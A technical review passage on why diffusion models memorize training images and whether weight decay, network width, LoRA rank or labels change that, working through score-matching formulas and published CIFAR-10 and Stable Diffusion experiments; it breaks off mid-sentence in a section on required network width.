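# Weight decay and network width as remedies for memorization in trained generative networks

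## Why a well-trained generative network can end up copying its data

A generative network is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Some of these networks also return near-copies of individual training examples, a failure called memorization. This is a problem because training sets contain private and copyrighted material, and because a network that can only repeat its data is of little use as a generator. Most researchers treat memorization as a kind of overfitting, in which the network fits the accidental details of its training set as well as the pattern behind them. Two familiar remedies for overfitting involve settings that anyone training a network has to choose anyway. These are weight decay, which keeps the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) small, and width, the number of units in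 each layer.

The function that a perfectly trained diffusion model computes has an exact formula, and a model that follows it copies its training data. This makes diffusion models, the family behind many image generators, good for testing whether these remedies work.

### How a diffusion model generates

Training scales each example $x$ by a factor $\alpha_t$ and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of size $\sigma_t$, which gives $z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$. The index $t$ runs from 0, where there is no noise, to a final value where $z_t$ is almost entirely noise. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and outputs a direction towards cleaner data. Generation starts from pure noise, takes a small step in the direction the network gives, lowers the noise level, and repeats until the noise is gone.

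That direction has a precise definition. At every noise level the noised data have a probability density, and the gradient of the logarithm of this density, the score, points to where noised data become more common. With the score of the real data distribution (the true score), the procedure turns noise into fresh draws from that distribution. Nobody has the true score. Developers have a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and they fit a network $s_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ by denoising score matching, a regression on the added noise. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

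$$J(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon/\sigma_t + s_\theta(z_t, t) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $z_t$ is the noised version of a training example picked at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the examples, the noise levels and the noise. The loss is smallest when the network's output, averaged over examples and noise, comes as close as possible to $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$, the direction that would undo the noise.

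### The function that minimises the loss

Suppose the network could represent any function whatever. Training could then set its output at each noisy point $z$ separately, and the best output follows from a short calculation. Any training example could have produced $z$, given the right noise. For $x_n$ the right noise is $\epsilon = (z - \alpha_t x_n)/\sigma_t$, so the regression target is $(\alpha_t x_n - z)/\sigma_t^2$, an arrow from $z$ to the scaled training example. The chance that $x_n$ lands at $z$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|z-\alpha_t x_n\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)$. A squared error over several competing targets has its minimum at their weighted average, and therefore

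$$s^*(z,t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n(z)\,\frac{\alpha_t x_n - z}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad w_n(z) = \frac{\exp(-\|z-\alpha_t x_n\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)}{\sum_{m}\exp(-\|z-\alpha_t x_m\|^2/2\sigma_t^2)} .$$

The $w_n$ are softmax weights, so they are positive, sum to one, and are largest for the examples nearest to $z$. $s^*$ is the empirical score, the score of the noised training set. Gu and colleagues also show that the loss equals half the average squared distance between $s_\theta$ and $s^*$, plus a constant that does not depend on the network. Copying is therefore the exact target of the regression at every step of training. The constant is positive because $z$ does not determine which noise produced it. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the training loss therefore cannot reach zero even at its minimum, so a loss well above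 zero does not show that a model has avoided copying.

Two training points on a line, at $-1$ and $+1$, are enough to illustrate the mechanism. With $\alpha_t = 1$ and noise level $\sigma$, the weighted average of the two points is $D(z) = \tanh(z/\sigma^2)$, and the empirical score is $(D(z)-z)/\sigma^2$. Consider the score at $z = 0.5$. With large noise, $\sigma = 2$, the weights are 0.56 on $+1$ and 0.44 on $-1$, the average is 0.12, and the score is $-0.09$, a weak pull towards the middle. With small noise, $\sigma = 0.2$, the weight on $-1$ is only about one in a hundred billion, and the score is $+12.5$, a strong pull towards the training point at $+1$.

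If the two points had been drawn from a standard normal distribution, the true score at $z = 0.5$ would be $-0.10$ at the large noise level and $-0.48$ at the small one. The true score and the score computed from the two points are nearly equal at high noise but have opposite signs at low noise, so whether a model copies depends mostly on its output at low noise.

Sampling turns this pull into a copy. In the deterministic version of the procedure, a step from noise level $\sigma$ down to $\sigma'$ replaces $z$ by $(\sigma'/\sigma)\,z + (1-\sigma'/\sigma)\,D(z)$, which moves it part of the way to the weighted average. Five noise levels, starting from $z = 0.5$, give this path:

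| Noise level σ | Position z | Weight on the point at +1 | Weighted average D(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.651 | 0.302 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.921 | 0.842 |
| 0.2 | 0.628 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | | |

The position moves inwards while the two points share the weight. Then the softmax shifts the weight towards one of them. The last step, to zero noise, outputs $D(z)$, which by now is a training point. A start at $-0.5$ ends at $-1$ by symmetry. Gu and colleagues derive the general result that the sampler returns the training example nearest to its current position as the last noise level shrinks to zero. This holds for both the deterministic sampler and the one that injects fresh noise at each step.

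### Why most models do not copy

Practical diffusion models mostly do not copy their training data, although by this account every successful one should. Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a strong image model, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. None of the 10,000 images they generated counted as a copy at any point in training. With 20,000 or 10,000 training pictures, the share of copies stayed close to zero. The predicted copying appeared only on much smaller sets. With 1,000 pictures and ten times the usual number of passes through the data, more than 90% of the output was copies, and with 5,000 pictures and the same long training, the share was about 9%. Large commercial-scale models also copy, but rarely. Gu and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who identified 50 memorized training images among 175 million that they generated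 with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion.

Real networks do not reach $s^*$, perhaps because they cannot represent it, or because they can but the optimiser never gets there. The optimiser may fail because the loss is convex in the network's outputs but not in its weights. Marion and Wu sort the published explanations into three families: limited capacity relative to the size of the dataset, side effects of the optimisation (including stopping training before copying begins), and built-in biases of the architecture. Width directly affects capacity. Weight decay affects the optimisation, and it changes where training ends as well as the path it takes, because a training rule that also shrinks the weights no longer settles at the minimum of the original loss.

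### Weight decay comes in two forms

Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g_k$ the gradient of the loss at training step $k$, and $\lambda$ the decay coefficient. The basic update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_k - \eta\, g_k .$$

With weight decay, each training step multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one and then applies the usual gradient step. A weight with no influence on the loss shrinks exponentially toward zero, while any other weight settles where the loss gradient balances the shrinkage.

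Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient. Under plain stochastic gradient descent this gives exactly the same update as weight decay, which is why many people use "weight decay" and "L2 regularization" as synonyms. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates that the two are not equivalent for gradient descent with momentum or for Adam, the optimiser that most diffusion models use.

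Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient, and it divides the step by $\sqrt{v}$. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far per step as weights with large ones. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient is also divided by $\sqrt{v}$, so each step shrinks the weight by roughly $\eta\lambda\theta/\sqrt{v}$. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW, a variant that applies the decay directly to the weights and removes $\eta\lambda\theta$ per step regardless of the gradients.

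The gap can be enormous. Take a weight of size 1, a coefficient of 0.01, and the learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ that Gu and colleagues used:

| Typical gradient of the weight | Shrinkage per step, penalty under Adam | Shrinkage per step, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.000002 |
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

In the last row, the penalty makes up most of the gradient, and Adam moves the weight towards zero at nearly full speed, a hundred times faster than AdamW does. Individual weights in a large network tend to have gradients far below 1, so the same coefficient will usually shrink them more as a penalty under Adam than as decoupled decay.

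Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when the optimiser scales updates differently for different weights, no penalty coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. The penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than other weights, while decoupled decay shrinks all weights at the same rate. In their image-classification experiments, AdamW, which is Adam with decoupled decay, reached a test error about 15% lower in relative terms than Adam with the penalty. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), the size at which weights finally settle depends on the size of the gradients under Adam with a penalty, but not under AdamW.

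Even within AdamW, the effect of the coefficient depends on the learning rate. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that AdamW's weights amount to a moving average of recent updates over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 500,000 steps with the numbers above. The 1,000-picture runs of Gu and colleagues last about 78,000 steps (40,000 passes in batches of 512), so a decoupled decay of 0.01 would shrink an idle weight by only about 15% over an entire run. Applied as a penalty under Adam, the same 0.01 would bring that weight close to zero within about 10,000 steps.

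In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the option named "weight decay" does different things in different optimisers. According to the reference page *Adam*, it is the penalty, with a default of 0. In *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, it is decoupled decay, with a default of 0.01. Wang and Aitchison also note that PyTorch multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate while the original AdamW paper does not, so a value from that paper produces a different amount of decay in PyTorch. Gu and colleagues name Adam as their optimiser, which suggests that their decay values are penalties. Their default is zero, like that of the standard diffusion recipes they follow, and the people who build these models have generally not used weight decay.

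### Width and depth

Width is the number of units in a layer, or the number of channels in a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image. Depth is the number of layers. A layer that connects $W$ units to $W$ others has $W^2$ weights, one for each pair, so a stack of $L$ such layers has about $LW^2$. For convolutional layers, these counts are multiplied by a constant that depends on the filter size. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it.

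Gu and colleagues use U-Nets, image networks that shrink a picture in stages and then enlarge it again, and set their width by choosing a base number of channels. Raising that number from 128 to 320 gives a network with about 219 million parameters. The parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, and the square of 320/128 is 6.25, so the narrow version should have around 35 million. Going from 2 to 12 blocks of layers at each resolution, with the width held at 128, gives only about 138 million. Because widening a network adds so many parameters, we cannot tell from an experiment that varies width alone whether a change in copying comes from the network's shape or from its number of parameters.

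### Counting copies and judging quality

A generated sample usually counts as memorized if its distance to the nearest training example is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. For example, an image at distances 2 and 9 from its two nearest training images has a ratio of 0.22 and counts as a copy, while one at distances 6 and 9 has a ratio of 0.67 and does not. The memorization ratio is the share of generated samples that count as memorized, so 850 copies among 10,000 images give 8.5%. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) states the same test in squared distances, with a threshold of one ninth.

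The threshold of one third is a convention that Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2023 because it agreed well with human judgement of what looks like a copy. If the training set contains the same picture twice, a perfect copy of it lies equally close to both, so the test misses it. The test can also miss a mirrored or shifted copy, because it measures distance pixel by pixel. Gu and colleagues switched off data augmentation (training on altered versions of each image) to avoid such ambiguities. In very low dimensions, the test can also mistake new samples for copies. Among points scattered evenly over a plane, a new random point counts as a copy one time in nine by chance, but in 32 dimensions this almost never happens. Marion and Wu use a different measure, which counts a sample as a copy when its similarity to a training image exceeds 0.6 in the feature space of a network built for copy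 detection, so their percentages are not interchangeable with those from the one-third test.

A low memorization ratio is easy to get, since a model that outputs pure noise never copies anything. Marion and Wu therefore distinguish novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the quality of the samples and their match to the real data distribution. They say a model generalizes when it has both. This excludes the noise model, which has no fidelity, and any model that achieves high fidelity by copying.

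The standard yardstick for fidelity is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes generated and reference images through a pretrained image classifier, summarises each set of features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $g$ stands for generated and $r$ for reference. Lower is better. The trouble is that nothing in the formula penalises copying. Gu and colleagues found that settings with more memorization tended to have lower FIDs, which is hardly surprising, as they computed the FID against the very training subset that the model was copying. Fresh reference images do not solve the problem. Marion and Wu measured the distance to training images and to held-out ones and saw almost no difference between the two, even as their models went over to copying,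 because both image sets come from the same distribution and lie close together in feature space.

This makes remedies hard to evaluate. When weight decay lowers the memorization ratio and the FID gets worse, the model may have lost fidelity, or it may only be producing fewer of the copies that had improved its FID. A small rise in FID can have either cause, but a collapse from recognisable photographs to blurs is a real loss. Telling the cases apart requires looking at the images or measuring fit to held-out data.

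### Why either setting might help

A narrow network may be unable to represent $s^*$. The formula for $s^*$ contains every training example, so a network that reproduces it must store them all in some form, and the size needed grows with the dataset. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan et al.) predicts a critical model size at which memorization becomes predominant. Older theories of capacity also suggest that a narrower network should memorize less, because it can represent fewer functions and so has less room to overfit.

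Weight decay is meant to keep a network from reproducing the steep changes in the empirical score. In the two-point example at $\sigma = 0.2$, that score jumps from about $-22$ at $z = -0.1$ to $+22$ at $z = +0.1$. A layer can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a factor that depends on its weights, so small weights throughout a network limit how abruptly its output can change. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* gives this limit as the reason to expect weight decay to work. The argument is weaker for networks with normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size and are common in image U-Nets. Halving the weights just before such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so decay on those weights changes the effective learning rate but does not directly limit steepness.

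Weight decay and network width affect image quality as well as copying. The true score of real photographs is itself a complicated function, so a network too narrow or too flat to reproduce its training set may also be unable to fit the true score. In that case, the memorization ratio drops only because the generated images are badly degraded.

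## Varying width and weight decay on small sets of CIFAR-10 images

Gu and colleagues tested both width and weight decay on the same task, in experiments posted in 2023 and published in 2025. They used small training sets because their models copied nothing when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the memorization ratio was already zero and could not be lowered. Marion and Wu later faced the same constraint. It is easy to get copying with very small training sets and good new images with large ones, but they found it hard to get both decent images and eventual copying from one set-up within their training budget.

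### The set-up and its yardstick

The basic network is a DDPM++ U-Net with two blocks of layers at each resolution. Its width setting, the channel multiplier, is 128, which gives 256 channels at every resolution. Gu and colleagues trained it with Adam for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Each picture is used equally often whatever the subset's size, so larger subsets take more training steps: about 78,000 for 1,000 pictures, 156,000 for 2,000 and 390,000 for 5,000.

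For each measurement, they generated 10,000 images, and they report the highest ratio a model reached at any point in training. The FID comes from the same 10,000 images, so it describes the model when it was copying most. Stopping training earlier might have produced a model that copied less. Most settings had only one run. When they repeated two of the 1,000-image experiments with three random seeds each, the ratio varied by less than 0.2 percentage points. They report no repeated runs for 2,000 images, where the basic network copies about 60% of the time and the ratio may well vary more.

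To compare whole configurations, they define effective model memorization (EMM), the size of the largest training set that a model still copies almost completely:

$$\mathrm{EMM}_\zeta = \max\{\,N : \mathbb{E}[R(N)] \ge 1-\zeta\,\},$$

where $R(N)$ is the memorization ratio after training on $N$ random examples. They set $\zeta = 0.1$, so the bar is 90% copies, and they estimate the EMM by training on several subset sizes and interpolating between the two on either side of the bar. The basic network copies 92.09% of the time with 1,000 pictures and 60.93% with 2,000, which puts its EMM a little above 1,000. The choice of 90% is arbitrary, though other values gave the same ordering of configurations. A low EMM does not mean that a model is safe. The basic network still produces 9% copies when trained on 5,000 pictures, nearly five times its EMM.

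### Wider networks copy more, deeper ones only sometimes

The EMM rises with every increase in width, from about 1,000 pictures at a channel multiplier of 128 to about 5,000 at 320. So on the same 5,000 pictures, the basic network copies 9% of the time and the widest one about 90%. Gu and colleagues also varied the multiplier from 64 to 256 on a fixed training set of 2,000 pictures. Each increase in width again led to more copying, at every stage of training. Shrinking the pictures from 32 to 16 pixels a side, with the network unchanged, raised the EMM to slightly over 4,000, nearly as large an effect as making the network two and a half times as wide.

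The EMM grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The basic network has an estimated 35 million parameters, or about 35,000 per memorized picture. The widest network has 219 million, or about 44,000 per picture. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so both networks need more than ten parameters for every number they reproduce.

Increasing the depth did not follow this pattern. With the multiplier held at 128, the EMM rose as the number of blocks per resolution went from 2 to 6, and then fell. At 12 blocks, the network has 138 million parameters but an EMM of only 1,000 to 2,000, or at least 69,000 parameters per image. At a multiplier of 256, the ratio rose and fell several times as depth increased. Limited capacity cannot explain the falls in EMM, because each block adds a correction to its input, and a deep network can match any shallower one by setting the extra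 corrections to zero. The EMM probably fell because very deep networks are harder to train, and Gu and colleagues mention that even deeper ones may fail to train at all.

Copying also depends on details of the architecture that a parameter count does not capture. On 1,000 pictures, DDPM++ copied more than 90% of the time, while NCSN++, a related U-Net, copied only about 45% of the time. The two encode the noise level differently, and putting the NCSN++ encoding into DDPM++ lowered copying substantially. The shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half of a U-Net to the second also had a large effect. When only one shortcut was kept, DDPM++ still copied more than 90% of the time if that shortcut was at full resolution, but some other choices of shortcut brought copying close to zero.

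A narrower network lowers the memorization ratio, but it is much less clear whether it also produces good new images, because the settings with fewer copies tended to have worse FIDs. Since training length was fixed, the results also don't show whether a narrow network cannot copy or only takes longer to start copying.

### Seven values of weight decay

Gu and colleagues tried seven weight decay coefficients on the basic network. "Distance" in this table is the average pixel distance from a generated image to its nearest training image. It is a second measure of copying and needs no threshold.

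| Weight decay | Copies, 1,000 pictures | FID | Distance | Copies, 2,000 pictures | FID | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.09% | 7.99 | 6.35 | 60.93% | 14.41 | 14.77 |
| 0.00001 | 91.67% | 8.17 | 6.45 | 61.63% | 15.73 | 14.63 |
| 0.0001 | 92.47% | 8.08 | 6.42 | 61.03% | 14.36 | 15.29 |
| 0.001 | 92.11% | 9.37 | 7.32 | 58.39% | 12.75 | 16.99 |
| 0.01 | 89.07% | 13.47 | 9.99 | 35.88% | 17.02 | 23.40 |
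| 0.05 | 13.79% | 41.08 | 26.69 | 0.03% | 51.70 | 38.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.33% | 63.78 | 34.44 | 0.00% | 48.21 | 39.51 |

Weight decay of up to 0.001 hardly changes the share of copies. Between 0.01 and 0.05, the share falls sharply and the FID gets much worse. With 1,000 images, a decay of 0.05 lowers the share from 92.09% to 13.79% but raises the FID from 7.99 to 41.08. No tested value eliminates copying while keeping the FID close to its original level. The experiments included no values between 0.01 and 0.05, where nearly all of the change happens, so a value in that range could offer a better compromise.

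The results for 2,000 pictures are more encouraging. A decay of 0.01 cuts the ratio from 60.93% to 35.88% with a fairly small rise in FID, from 14.41 to 17.02, though more than a third of the output still consists of copies. At 0.001 the ratio falls only slightly, to 58.39%, but the images move further from the training set and the FID improves to 12.75. This improvement of 1.66 over no decay could be a real gain in quality from mild weight decay. However, it rests on one run, and the FIDs for the three smaller coefficients, which should be nearly identical, differ by up to 1.37. With 1,000 pictures, the same coefficient made the FID worse.

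With 1,000 training images, a weight decay of 0.01 removes only three copies in every hundred generated images, yet the average distance to the nearest training image rises from 6.35 to 9.99. For those three images alone to cause that rise, each would have to move about 120 units further from its nearest training image, but the average distance is only 34 even for the model with the most weight decay. Most of the rise must therefore come from the other images. Nearly all of those are copies, so the copies have probably become less exact, though they still pass the one-third test.

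Other work has found the same trade-off. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) examines diffusion models that generate the weights of other neural networks, and reports that no change in model size, training length or regularization made the output substantially more novel without making it worse. However, *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* reports that, in experiments on simulated Gaussian mixture data, a suitable amount of weight decay reduced copying and improved the fit when data were scarce.

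### How much of the rise in FID is real damage

An FID measured against the training subset penalizes any model that stops copying, so a rise from 7.99 to 41.08 does not necessarily mean that the images are ruined. A model that returned each of its 1,000 training pictures equally often would score almost zero. Excellent new images would score higher, and even real CIFAR-10 photographs from outside the subset would score well above zero, because 1,000 pictures are a small and arbitrary sample of CIFAR-10. The FID usually relies on 2,048 features per image, and 1,000 pictures are too few to determine a covariance matrix of that size.

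Gu and colleagues do not report how fresh photographs would score against the subset, which makes the rise to 41.08 hard to interpret. If fresh photographs scored 30, most of the rise would come from the loss of copies, and weight decay would look like a decent remedy. If they scored 10, most of the rise would come from damage to the generated images.

Copies can also improve a model's FID because they are sharp. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 models on either side of the point where copying stops. With few training images, the models produce crisp near-replicas and have a low FID. With somewhat more, they produce new but blurrier images, and the FID is much higher. This happens without weight decay, so some of the worsening in FID that weight decay seems to cause may come from generating new images from little data. The pattern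 also extends beyond diffusion models. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analyses 500 legitimate entries to an image-generation competition, most of them variants of well-known generative adversarial networks, and reports that models with a better FID produced images closer to their training data.

Against a broader set of reference images, the mildly decayed models might have had a better FID than the undecayed one. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tracks a diffusion model as it trains on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and computes the FID against all of CIFAR-10, training and test images together. The FID falls until memorization begins and then slowly rises, because copying makes the output less varied.

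Still, the strongest decay almost certainly harms the generated images. At a decay of 0.1, the average distance to the nearest training image is 34.44 with 1,000 pictures and 39.51 with 2,000. If the two models produced images of similar quality, the distance should be smaller with 2,000 pictures, since a generated image is more likely to have a close neighbour in the larger set. Blurring is one plausible explanation, because a blurred image lies closer than a sharp one to most photographs. The 1,000-picture model also has the worst FID in the table. Among the 2,000-picture models, the scores at 0.05 and 0.1 are harder to compare, because FID is measured when a model's copying is heaviest, and a model that never copies has no such point.

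### Which form of weight decay

Gu and colleagues do not say whether their decay was decoupled. If it was, an idle weight shrinks by a factor $e$ (about 2.7) in $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, with $\eta = 2\times10^{-4}$:

| Weight decay | Steps to shrink by a factor e | Left after 78,000 steps (1,000 pictures) | Left after 156,000 steps (2,000 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000,000 | 98% | 97% |
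| 0.01 | 500,000 | 86% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 46% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 21% | 4% |

On this reading, the small coefficients fail to reduce copying because training ends long before they can shrink the weights much, and copying drops sharply when the shrinkage time roughly matches the length of the run. This would also help explain why the same coefficient has a larger effect with 2,000 images, where the runs last twice as long. A run at 0.001 would then be effectively a run without decay, so the flat upper half of the results would not be evidence about the effect of weight decay.

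One result suggests that the weight decay was not decoupled. At a coefficient of 0.001, the average distance to the nearest training image rises by 15% for both sizes of training set, well outside the scatter among the smaller coefficients. Decoupled decay could have removed at most 3% of any weight by that point in training, which seems too little to explain the rise. A penalty in the loss under Adam could easily explain it, because it shrinks weights with small gradients much faster. Anyone who reuses these coefficients with AdamW should expect a much weaker effect, at least in runs of this length.

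### Limiting the rank of a fine-tuning update

Gu and colleagues also tried another kind of restriction, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), when fine-tuning the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$. If $W$ is $d\times d$, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times d$, so the correction has $2dr$ adjustable numbers instead of $d^2$. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, much as width limits what a layer can compute.

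They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 images from Imagenette, a dataset with ten classes such as churches and golf balls. One group of models received the prompt "a picture" for every image, and the other received a prompt naming the image's class.

| Fine-tuning | Prompt | 400 pictures | 800 pictures | 2,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | plain | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | class name | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
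| LoRA, rank 256 | plain | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | class name | 5.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | plain | 0.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | class name | 8.77% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| All weights | plain | 21.95% | 7.30% | 0.06% |
| All weights | class name | 46.89% | 20.46% | 0.21% |

Copying increases with rank, and it is far higher with full fine-tuning than with any LoRA setting. The number of trained parameters cannot be the only reason for this gap, because at rank 1,024 a correction has at least as many trained parameters as the matrix itself when $d$ is below 2,048, as in most layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Full fine-tuning also used a different learning rate. The effect of dataset size is harder to isolate here than on CIFAR-10 because training always stopped after 400,000 images, so each picture appeared 1,000 times in the smallest set but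 only 200 times in the largest. The paper gives no quality scores for these models, so the model may have copied nothing at rank 16 because it had learned little about the new pictures.

*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) measured usefulness as well as copying in a language model. It reports fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on data that included medical records, at LoRA ranks from 4 to 1,024. When the training data repeated records ten times, the model memorized almost none of them at rank 4 and nearly half at rank 1,024. The highest rank did not give the best accuracy, so a smaller update reduced copying without an obvious loss of usefulness. *MemControl* extends the idea to medical image generation by searching for the best subset of parameters to fine-tune. It reports a better trade-off between quality and memorization than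 earlier methods, with as little as 0.019% of the parameters trained.

However, low rank doesn't always prevent memorization. People often train LoRA updates on only a few reference images, and *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that such updates can reproduce those images, sometimes down to the pixels.

### Labels can trigger copying at the same width

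Class names in the prompts doubled the share of copies in the models fully fine-tuned on 400 pictures, and Gu and colleagues found an even stronger effect on CIFAR-10. When they gave the network each picture's class as an extra input, the share of copies with 5,000 pictures rose from 9% to 23%. Random labels had about the same effect as true ones, so the information in the labels did not cause the increase. Copying increased with the number of different labels. The share of copies passed 90% with 1,000 different random labels and reached 99.66% with a unique label for every picture.

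The formula for the best possible score suggests why. With labels, the weighted average in the empirical score runs only over the training examples that share the given label. If each example has its own label $n$, the average has a single term:

$$s^*(z,n,t) = \frac{\alpha_t x_n - z}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

This is a straight line in $z$. In the earlier example with training points at $-1$ and $+1$ and noise level 0.2, the score without labels jumps from about $-22$ at $z=-0.1$ to $+22$ at $z=+0.1$. With a label that picks out the point at $+1$, it falls from 27.5 to 22.5 over the same interval. The network no longer has to determine from a noisy image which training example to return. It only has to store one picture per label, and limiting how steeply its output changes with $z$ does little to prevent that.

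Unique labels lead to memorization even on the full dataset. Gu and colleagues trained EDM, which has about 56 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with its own label. Within 12,000 epochs, more than 65% of its output was copies, while the same model without labels produced none. If the generated images covered the labels evenly, the network had stored over 32,000 images, at about 1,700 parameters each. The unlabelled networks needed at least 35,000 parameters per image. The labels add some storage, because each has its own small set of weights, but not enough to explain this gap. The unlabelled EDM could have stored far more of its training set than it reproduced, so a shortage of parameters alone does not explain why it copied nothing.

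Later work supports this account. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) retrains EDM on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of classes and finds that the gap between its errors on training images and on new ones grows at high noise but not at low noise. The formula predicts this, because at low noise the noisy image already identifies its source and a label adds nothing. Detailed conditions have the same effect outside photography. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), models copied more as their text prompts grew from phrases to paragraphs. Conditioning also interacts with width. In a later sweep on photographs of faces, *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) reports that copying began at smaller widths when the condition fixed more of the image.

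This is a serious complication for text-to-image models, because a detailed caption can act almost like a unique label. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) proposes training on noisy images to reduce copying. In a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, this barely helped until the researchers also used measures aimed at the captions. Weight decay and narrower layers might have the same limitation. Gu and colleagues varied weight decay only in models without labels, so their results do not show whether it would stop copying caused by labels.

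## Why copying needs a large and steep network

Gu and colleagues found that wider networks copy more and that strong weight decay stops copying, but their experiments do not explain either effect. Ye, Zhu, Tao and Chen propose an explanation in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, posted in November 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They argue that the empirical score has a lower training loss than the true score, but that a network needs more units to represent the empirical score as the training set grows, and cannot represent it with small weights because it changes too abruptly. Their theorems support a weaker version of this argument than the paper's abstract suggests.

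### The true score has the higher training loss

Since the empirical score minimises the training loss, the true score has a higher loss at every noise level. Ye and colleagues prove that the difference is exactly

$$\mathrm{Gap}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat p_t}\big\|\nabla\log\hat p_t(z)-\nabla\log p_t(z)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $p_t$ is the density of the noised real data and $\hat p_t$ that of the noised training set. This quantity is a Fisher divergence, and it is zero only if the two scores agree.

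The proof converts each score into an estimate of the clean example behind a noisy point $z$. The empirical score gives $\hat D(z)$, a weighted average of the training examples, and the true score gives $D(z)$, the corresponding average over the real distribution. If $z$ came from the training example $x_i$, the true score's error is $x_i - D(z)$, which is the sum of $x_i-\hat D(z)$ and $\hat D(z)-D(z)$. When we square this sum and average it, the cross term vanishes because $\hat D(z)$ is the weighted mean of the training examples that could have produced $z$. The true score's loss therefore equals the empirical score's loss plus the average squared distance between the two estimates.

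For data in well-separated clusters, the expected gap at low noise is at least a constant times

$$\frac{d}{\sigma_t^2}+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance within a cluster. The bound holds even when the number of training examples is exponentially large in $d$.

To see why the gap grows as the noise shrinks, consider data from a standard normal distribution. Let $\alpha_t^2 = 1-\sigma_t^2$, so that the noised data are standard normal too. Near a training example, the empirical score is almost exactly $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$, and its average squared length is $d/\sigma_t^2$. The true score is $-z$, with an average squared length of $d$ at every noise level. The gap is $d(1/\sigma_t^2-1)$, provided the noise is small enough that it is clear which training example each noised point came from. In 32 dimensions, the gap is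 96 at a noise level of 0.5, 3,168 at 0.1, and about 320,000 at 0.01. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves for one-dimensional data that the loss of the empirical score falls to zero as the noise does, so at low noise the gap makes up nearly all of the true score's loss.

Some of this growth depends on how the loss weights the noise levels. Many diffusion models learn to predict the noise $\epsilon$ instead of the score, which multiplies the squared error by $\sigma_t^2$. The gap in the example then becomes $d(1-\sigma_t^2)$ and never exceeds 32. The true score still has the higher loss at every noise level, but low noise levels no longer dominate the total.

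More data closes the gap extremely slowly. Ye and colleagues give a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. In 32 dimensions, halving $n^{-1/d}$ takes $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, times as many examples. They conclude that a good optimiser will drive a sufficiently expressive network towards copying, which leaves open how expressive it has to be.

### How the required width depends on the data

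Theorem 5.1 of the paper concerns plain ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. For every sufficiently small tolerance $\epsilon$ (here an error, not the noise), some network approximates the empirical score and some network approximates the true score, with widths

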